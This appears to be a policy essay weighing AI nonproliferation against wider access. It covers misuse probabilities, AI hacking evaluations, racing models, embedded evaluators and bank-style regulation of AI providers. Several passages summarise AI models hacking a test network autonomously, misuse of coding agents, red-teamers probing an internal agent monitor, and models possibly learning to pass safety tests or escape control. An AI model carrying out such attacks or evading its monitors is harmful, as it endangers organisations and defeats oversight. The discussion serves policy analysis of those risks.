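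Bostrom's hypothesis supports restrictions on AI less directly than it seems. He thinks restricting access to materials and instruments works well against some threats but is useless once the ingredients are everywhere. He calls censorship a stopgap at best. His general solution for weapons that individuals can make is policing that catches people while they prepare. In the extreme version he describes, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the downsides and asks readers not to infer that they are small.

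So a defender of nonproliferation who relies on Bostrom has an argument for delay, to give protective technology time to arrive first. If it never arrives, the argument leads to surveillance that would concentrate power far more than any licence for AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of strong measures say where they would stop applies fully here.

### When the least careful developer decides

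Wider access can also do harm when nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error. Even if the action is harmful, it goes ahead if one member overestimates its value enough. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and they became a major pest.

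Suppose publishing a model's weights would have a net value of −1, and each developer that has such a model estimates this value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A developer could publish only if the benefit looks well above zero, with a higher bar when more developers face the same choice. Or the developers could vote. With five developers, the chance of a harmful release is 58% if each decides alone, but about 3% if a majority has to agree. A majority would still approve a release worth +1 about 97% of the time.

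However, nobody can currently hold such a vote among American and Chinese developers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws may only move the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country that has the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. If one country bans open weights, the decision is therefore left to the most permissive of the others.

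The unilateralist's curse also affects approval systems. If a release needs the consent of five agencies, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good model, 58% of good models will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as the same problem in reverse. A restriction that requires many sign-offs lowers the risk of releasing a harmful model but raises the risk of blocking a good one.

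Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support them, since many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its case around this concession. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past a strong habit of deference may have offset the curse. A developer that wrongly withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo a wrong decision to publish. This favours caution with models close to a dangerous capability, but it doesn't justify withholding ordinary ones.

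### How the odds change with the number of actors

If each of n actors independently has a chance p of carrying out an attack in a given year, each has a chance 1 − p of not doing so. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented p of 0.1%, then 0.05% to represent better defences that halve each attack's chance of success.

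| Actors with access | Chance of an attack in a year, p = 0.1% | With defences that halve p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

In the defenders' case, going from 10 actors to 1,000 raises the risk from 1% to 63%. Defences that stop half of all attacks lower it only to 39%. To get back to 1% with 1,000 actors, defences would have to cut p, each actor's chance of a successful attack, a hundredfold.

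The formula gives the chance of at least one attack, which is the right measure only if one attack is ruinous. If each attack does limited damage, as most fraud and hacking does, the expected number of attacks matters more. That number is n × p, or one a year with 1,000 actors, and halving p halves it. Better defences therefore help much more against harms a society can absorb than against those it can't.

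### Where the formula misleads

Real attackers are not independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's advice on some kind of attack works, and that each actor has a 1% chance a year of succeeding if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%. With ten actors, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is still about 1%, but with 1,000 it is 10%, compared with 63% if the actors were independent. The expected number of attacks is the same in both cases, because about ten would succeed in a year if the advice worked. Attackers also copy each other. Bostrom expects that one attack with a new weapon would give other people the idea.

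Few people have both the intent and the skill, so n is far smaller than the number of users. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and if one in 20 of them had the patience, money and ability to carry out a project with a model's help, n would be 400. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. Critics can cite this to show how hard such attacks are, though defenders can answer that a good adviser might have noticed the mistake.

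Only the risk that AI adds counts against wider access. If 1,000 actors would each have a 0.08% chance of succeeding in a given year without the model, the risk that at least one succeeds is already 55%, and raising each actor's chance to 0.1% adds eight percentage points. If they would have had no chance without the model, it adds all 63 percentage points. Similarly, when a rival's model is nearly as good and free to download, restricting one company's model prevents only the risk it adds beyond the rival's.

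The value of p is also unknown, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more. Bostrom argues that such uncertainty makes partial measures weak, and guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the expected number of attacks a year is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The chance of at least one attack then averages 53%, and halving every value lowers it only to 49%, because in most of the seven cases an attack was already either nearly certain or very unlikely. Cutting every value a hundredfold lowers it to 25%.

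This counts against both mild defences and mild restrictions. A rule that keeps a dangerous model from half the people who would abuse it does almost nothing, while one that keeps it from 99% of them does a lot. Defenders therefore need a restriction that stops nearly all of these people for as long as it lasts.

### What would spread

The best recent evidence of what wider access would let people do comes from hacking. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it without human help in every run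 they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The AI Security Institute put the median cost at $168. At that price, $168,000 pays for 1,000 attempts, so for hacking, n depends more on attackers' budgets than on the number of attackers.

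The test had no security team trying to stop the intruder, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. They better indicate what someone could do with an equally skilled open-weight model, since that person could remove its safeguards. OpenAI has not published the weights of either Astra model. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and if that continues, models with similar hacking skill will be free to download during 2027. The lack of a security team is also realistic for many small organisations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

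Developers can make an open model less dangerous before they publish it. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid what AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model scored 33%.

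Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this an unusually frank account for a product launch, though Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so nobody outside the company could check the figures. The removal had a modest effect, erasing about a sixth of the gain since the previous model. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twice with the trimmed model succeeds 96% of the time, more often than one who tries once with the untrimmed model. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing material back in. Still, Moonshot did this voluntarily and kept selling a strong model, so developers can remove some dangerous skill and still release their models openly. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a US ban on open weights and wants the US to develop better ways of removing dangerous skills and share them with China.

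### Who misuses AI now

The known cases mostly involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Neither attacker needed a copy of the weights, so keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse.

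Anthropic caught both because the work ran on its own servers. Nobody keeps comparable records for models run privately, so published cases will understate the misuse of open-weight models by an unknown amount. A low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. Many reported incidents at one company may only reflect that it monitors for misuse.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has become more worried about this. In August 2025 it announced a project, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), to map how malicious actors could get AI and then assess whether existing arms control frameworks could help. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026), Lopez Conte warned of growing risks as open-source AI spreads among malicious non-state actors, and found that policy had not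 kept pace. An informed warning is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't provide a value for n or p.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, published by the Brookings Institution in January 2026, four American and Chinese scholars discuss the same threat. The first essay, by Kyle Chan, lists ways small groups could use AI, from phishing and deepfakes to running thousands of hacking agents in parallel, but doesn't document actual attacks. Biological weapons concern him most. Chan wants the two governments to agree on common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't just pick the least restricted model, and to share information about people who try to misuse models. That information would have to come mostly from companies that host their own models.

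His Chinese colleagues share the concern but not the usual remedy. Qi Haotian argues that the danger depends on how much AI adds to an actor's existing skills and on which other safeguards are missing. A tool for designing biological molecules is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. He wants stronger institutions and technical safeguards, and warns that broad limits on AI could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks the nuclear model can't simply be applied to AI, because it relied on controlling rare materials, while AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. He recommends several layers of control aimed at the most catastrophic uses instead of general denial of the technology. American chip controls target China, which gives Chinese scholars a reason to dislike technology denial, but an American contributor, Michael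 O'Hanlon, also thinks AI and biology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because laboratories and computers lack a large, distinctive footprint.

### What defenders gain, and for which harms it is too little

Critics of nonproliferation answer that wider access also equips defenders, who greatly outnumber attackers, and that governments can stop attacks at later steps. The clearest examples of the first point come from software. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox protected every user who installed them, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion.

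Suppose an attack needs five steps, and an amateur has a 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If a model makes one step certain, the chance rises fivefold to 0.16%. A check that halves the chance of success at another step brings it down to 0.08%. This supports the critics to some extent, since a barrier at any step protects against every attacker, whatever model they used. But cancelling the model's help with one step takes more than two such checks, and cancelling its help with two steps takes nearly five.

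The critics' answer is strong for fraud, phishing and deepfakes. Criminals can already use older models, so limiting frontier models would deny them little, and societies can absorb some of the damage while banks and platforms adapt. The answer is weaker for hacking. The Astra models carried out the whole break-in themselves, so there was no physical step at which to stop them. Defence depends on whether organisations install fixes in time, and a hospital with old systems and no security staff gains much less from a powerful model than the attacker does.

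The answer is weakest for a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Access to the same model may help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test and manufacture it while people are falling ill. One release can be enough, so a low expected number of attacks is not reassuring, and the formula applies in its harshest form. The later steps that governments can guard all come before the release. Bostrom suggests that, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could leave synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. That would hinder people wherever they had learned the method, even from an old textbook, but it would also restrict access and create a chokepoint. Critics of nonproliferation who favour screening DNA orders have accepted a milder version of this trade-off for biology while opposing it for AI.

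## The reply that fewer developers are easier to oversee

Leaving DNA synthesis to a few monitored providers makes sense only because inspectors can keep up with a few providers. Defenders of nonproliferation make the same argument about AI, saying that a government can get to know five frontier developers well, but not five hundred. If they are right, the concentration that critics complain about also makes control possible. In 2026 outside evaluators got unusually deep access to one frontier developer, which provides some evidence about how much an overseer sees and what it can do with the knowledge.

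### What small numbers make easier

Inspection takes skilled people. In 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Repeating it four times a year would take about 550 person-weeks, or 12 people, for five developers and 120 people for 50. The industry could pay for either, since Anthropic alone has a run rate of $81 billion, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Cost is therefore a weak reason to want few developers. The shortage of people who can do the work is a better reason, especially for governments, which pay less than AI companies do.

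The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only for models that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate in time. The framework relies on a new industry of private assessors, but the review suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

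A small group can also agree more easily to slow down. Suppose a pause collapses as soon as one company breaks it, and each company has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word. The pause holds 77% of the time with five companies and 8% of the time with 50. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that month asked all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. Favourable responses are easy to give, though, and nobody has yet tested whether these companies would keep such an agreement.

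### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known mathematical version of the claim that fewer developers are safer. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

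A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e). The cut also costs it ε/n, the extra chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

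s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, that is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so halving either one has the same effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster.

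| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger throughout the table, but extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

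The table also shows that teams take more risks when they know how close the race is, which weakens the case for having evaluators publish how fast each developer is progressing. The effect is small if the teams already know their own strength, and with five teams it almost vanishes.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which lower enmity without reducing the number of teams.

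The model leaves out a lot that matters for policy. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can correct some mistakes. It treats precautions only as a disadvantage, although customers avoid products that misbehave. It covers only disasters caused by carelessness, not misuse or what the winner does with its power. It also has no regulator.

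Competition might even improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on rivals competing for the same staff.

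### Rules for the largest developers

If a few developers matter most, the law can put duties on them and leave everyone else alone. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. Their approach would regulate companies based on characteristics such as how much they spend on AI research and development. Most proposals instead start from the properties of a model, usually its training compute. Regulating the company makes sense because many dangers arise before a model is released, for instance from poor security or careless internal use. It also spares start-ups that adapt other people's models.

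Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold can miss developers that trail the frontier but train models efficiently. For example, the developer of Kimi K2.5 might fall below a line that catches OpenAI. Such a rule is good at covering frontier developers but not at covering everyone with a given dangerous capability.

Amodei's proposals became stricter over 2026. In June he argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that combined duties on frontier developers with public investment in resilience. In September Amodei asked companies to give evaluators employee-like access, asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development together, and asked the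 United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human help), and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

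The five principles all govern what developers do, and none of them caps the number of developers. Only the export controls in Amodei's plan limit who can compete.

### What evaluators inside Anthropic could report

Anthropic gave outsiders more access as the year went on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on one internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-member METR team had begun to receive access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

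METR's study of Anthropic's pace, which began in August, shows what such access can produce. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing, headcount and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither requested nor received direct access to those models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

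METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On that index, Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because others tune their models more closely to the tests. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that growth in computing power did not explain it.

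Outsiders could not have learned this from released models alone. They also learned that Anthropic's public account had been too mild. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup by a factor of just under two, and that it acknowledged the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

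However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says the redactions covered the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, though Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that they also covered the analysis of what might slow progress down. The public therefore got METR's verdict on whether the acceleration will feed on itself, but not the means to check it.

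Anthropic's reason for the redactions goes beyond self-interest. Evidence that helps rivals go faster could make the race worse, which is close to what the racing model predicts. But that is an argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, and a government agency or a second evaluator could still see it in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

METR had no power to act on what it found. Anthropic's policy defines the threshold as roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met. Cotra thought METR's published findings already showed that it had. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed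 in current ones. Anthropic had warned in the filing before the amendment that this might happen imminently, so METR's report may have made no difference to the decision.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement, which it announced in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Earlier work suggests that narrower access can still be useful. In a three-week exercise described on METR's website, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They could not have done this with an open-weight model, because the monitoring system exists only inside the company.

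### Whom the overseer depends on

METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, but it accepts free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its record gives little sign that fear of losing this access has softened its judgement. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

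Still, all of this access depends on the companies' consent, and a developer that disliked a review could stop inviting the reviewers. An evaluator that could work with five developers can continue if one refuses, but if a restriction left only one developer, its refusal would end the evaluator's work on frontier models. A legal right of access would solve this problem better than having more developers would.

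The overseers are concentrated too. METR now works inside both leading companies, so a blind spot in its methods would affect what the public hears about both. It is also a target for attackers, who stole one of its keys for using public models, according to a disclosure METR made in August. Someone later probed its systems systematically. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but evaluators with employee-like access at several developers would be a far more valuable target than evaluators who test public models.

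### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September, Karpf, who writes about technology executives, had objected that Anthropic wanted to help write the rules of a race it was winning, and that it was about to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts such accusations.

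The charge fits some of his proposals better than others. Like licences, audits and risk assessments burden the largest firms least, but the waiting period would hurt the leading developer most. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders on 3 December, so a leader that stopped development for 90 days would lose almost its whole lead to a competitor that kept going. The proposed wait would shrink the lead by less, since it covers only the use of a new model to build the next. Even so, a company looking for protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for it.

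The reception doesn't suggest a united industry either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes it as chilly outside Anthropic, although the heads of several rival companies had supported the September call. Sacks could correctly answer that one dominant firm can capture a regulator on its own.

The risk of regulatory capture also grows as the number of firms shrinks. Five companies can coordinate their lobbying almost as easily as they can coordinate a pause, and the officials who supervise them will have few other places to learn about frontier AI or find their next job. Governments can limit this risk by paying their specialists well and restricting moves between the agency and the industry. They can also include some rules that burden the leading company more than its competitors.

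### Fewer people looking

A few inspectors with deep access are a poor substitute for a research community, because nobody yet knows exactly what to inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies make few standard claims that an auditor could verify. Good scores on safety tests may only show that the model learned to pass them in training. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agree on how to keep books. AI evaluators have no agreed methods, so other researchers need to see their evidence and argue about it.

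A ban on publishing weights takes away the models that any university can inspect and modify, a loss Narayanan and Kapoor count among the drawbacks of nonproliferation. With fewer developers, researchers also have fewer independent designs to compare. Embedded evaluators make up for only part of the loss. Six evaluators at Anthropic can see training records that no outsider could get from published weights, but they can't try a thousand ideas at once, and others can't repeat their work without the same access.

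Much safety research doesn't need the best model. A researcher studying how deception arises may learn a lot from an open model that is six months old. The loss to safety research would therefore be largest if a restriction also covered older models, and fairly small if it covered only the newest and most dangerous ones.

### Punishing a firm nobody can replace

An overseer deters misconduct only if developers expect a penalty. Suppose that with many developers, a serious breach of the rules has a 40% chance of being discovered, and that the government suspends the developer in half of those cases. A developer that breaks the rules then faces a 20% chance of suspension. Now suppose that only two developers remain and that closer inspection raises the chance of discovery to 80%. If the government suspends the developer in only 10% of those cases, because doing so would stop half the economy's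 software, the chance of suspension falls to 8%. Each developer then has less reason to follow the rules, even though a breach is twice as likely to be discovered.

These numbers are invented, but the hesitation is realistic. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June had other models to use, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI after falling out with Anthropic. A government with no alternative supplier would have found it much harder to act in either case, and the developer would have known that.

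Other penalties would not disrupt customers. Stopping a company from training its next model would hurt its prospects without interrupting service to hospitals, and Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would allow a government to do this. Fines and the removal of executives would also work on an irreplaceable firm, as they do on large banks. Defenders of concentration need to specify which powers the overseer would have, because the one people usually imagine, shutting the company down, becomes less credible with every competitor that leaves.

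### Limiting developers or supervising them

Defenders often treat a small number of developers and close supervision as one policy, but a government can have either without the other. In an example from the racing model, supervision reduces risk more. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and μ and e both equal 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a regulator forces both teams up to 0.9, the risk falls to 10%, and it would be 10% with fifty teams too. Merging five unsupervised teams into two lowers the risk only from 80% to 50%.

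Supervision helps even if it covers only one of the two teams. If the regulator holds one team to 0.9, the other does best by choosing about 0.75, because it can get ahead without cutting as many corners. The risk is then about 20%. A government that supervises its own developers but can't reach a foreign one may therefore still get most of the benefit, as long as the foreign developer cares about avoiding disaster. A team that didn't care would cut its precautions however careful its rival was.

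The evidence from 2026 fits this. METR learned what it did because Anthropic gave it access, and it would have learned the same if there had been ten frontier developers. The market was already highly concentrated when Anthropic understated its pace in August, and the public heard the better estimate only after an outsider had examined the private figures.

Limiting the number of developers helps when supervisors can't reach them. Nobody can place evaluators with every group that downloads a model and retrains it, or with a company that hides its work. This is a reason to control the publication of the most dangerous models' weights. It is a much weaker reason to deny a license to a sixth developer willing to accept embedded evaluators, since quarterly assessments like METR's would occupy only two or three more people.

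## Regulating AI providers like systemically important banks

Governments already supervise a small group of firms that they can't easily shut down. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, lending froze around the world, and governments spent public money to save other large banks, then looked for ways to avoid doing so again. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a package of measures in November 2011 and named an initial group of banks, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). If the world ends up relying on a few AI providers, whether because of a restriction or training costs, those measures are an obvious model.

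### How regulators score a bank

A bank's systemic importance is how much its failure would harm others. The Basel Committee, which writes banking standards that national regulators apply, sets out a way to score it in *Global systemically important banks* (2019). The score has five categories, each worth 20%: size, links to other financial institutions (interconnectedness), the difficulty of replacing the bank's services (substitutability), complexity, and activity in foreign countries.

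Each category has one or more indicators, such as the value of the payments a bank processes. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. Regulators average the indicator scores within each category, then average the five category scores.

The standard includes an example of an invented bank that gets 250 points for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 63 for foreign activity. It would get 837 for substitutability, mainly because it holds a fifth of the securities that the sample's banks hold for clients. But the committee caps that category at 500, because it had affected the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than the committee intended. The bank's final score, the average of the five categories,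 is 283. Without the cap it would be 350.

Banks with at least 130 points go on the list and must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that takes losses before depositors or lenders do. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sorts them into five "buckets". The lowest, from 130 to 229 points, requires extra capital worth 1% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and the highest, from 530 to 629, requires 3.5%. The invented bank falls in the second bucket, at 1.5%, so with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets it would need €15 billion of extra capital. Without the cap it would be in the third bucket and need €20 billion.

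The FSB's latest list of global systemically important banks, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and none in the fifth, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. Surcharges rise with each bucket to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important, and the empty top bucket suggests that they may have some effect. National regulators can also set higher surcharges. Six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel standard, and the gap is the widest on record, according to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

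The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do and, by design, excludes how likely the failure is, so a very safe bank and a reckless one can get the same score. Regulators deal with recklessness through other rules.

### What a listed bank must do

Listed banks face stricter rules on capital, loss-absorbing debt, supervision and how regulators could close them (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Loss-absorbing debt is long-term borrowing that regulators can cancel or turn into shares when a bank fails. The FSB's standard requires a listed bank's capital and loss-absorbing debt to total at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets. If a bank with €1 trillion of these assets has €180 billion of capital and loss-absorbing debt combined and loses €100 billion, its shareholders and bondholders can cover the loss without taxpayers' money.

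A listed bank also writes a plan for its own orderly failure, often called a living will, which explains how regulators could sell or close each part while payments continue. Supervisors run stress tests, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes as checks on whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's collapse and works back to what could cause it, which is more useful when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

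### The MetLife case

AI developers aren't banks, so US regulation of non-bank financial companies is a closer precedent. After the crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, place these companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision if their distress could threaten financial stability. The council chose the insurers AIG and Prudential and the finance company GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

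MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, ruled in its favor. She found that the council had broken its own guidance by assuming MetLife was in distress without assessing how likely that was, and that it had ignored what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018. Meanwhile, GE Capital had sold most of its business and been removed from the list, and by October 2018 the council had released AIG and Prudential too.

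The rules have since changed with the politics. The council tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of that in 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). A law for AI providers would therefore need to specify whether officials must show that a failure is likely and whether they must weigh the cost of designation, questions the MetLife case left to a judge. Otherwise a developer with $81 billion in annual revenue could easily afford to litigate these questions. GE Capital's example is more encouraging, because if designation is meant to make companies less dangerous to others, one that shrinks to escape it has done what regulators wanted.

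### Scoring an AI provider

The Basel categories carry over fairly well to AI providers, but the indicators need replacing. In a hypothetical example, Provider A sells a popular chatbot to the public. Provider B has a seventh of A's revenue, but hospitals, utilities and software companies have built its models into their systems.

| Category | Possible indicator | Sector total | Provider A | A's points | Provider B | B's points |
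|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yearly revenue from AI | $200 billion | $70 billion | 3,500 | $10 billion | 500 |
| Interconnectedness | Other companies' AI products that use its models | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
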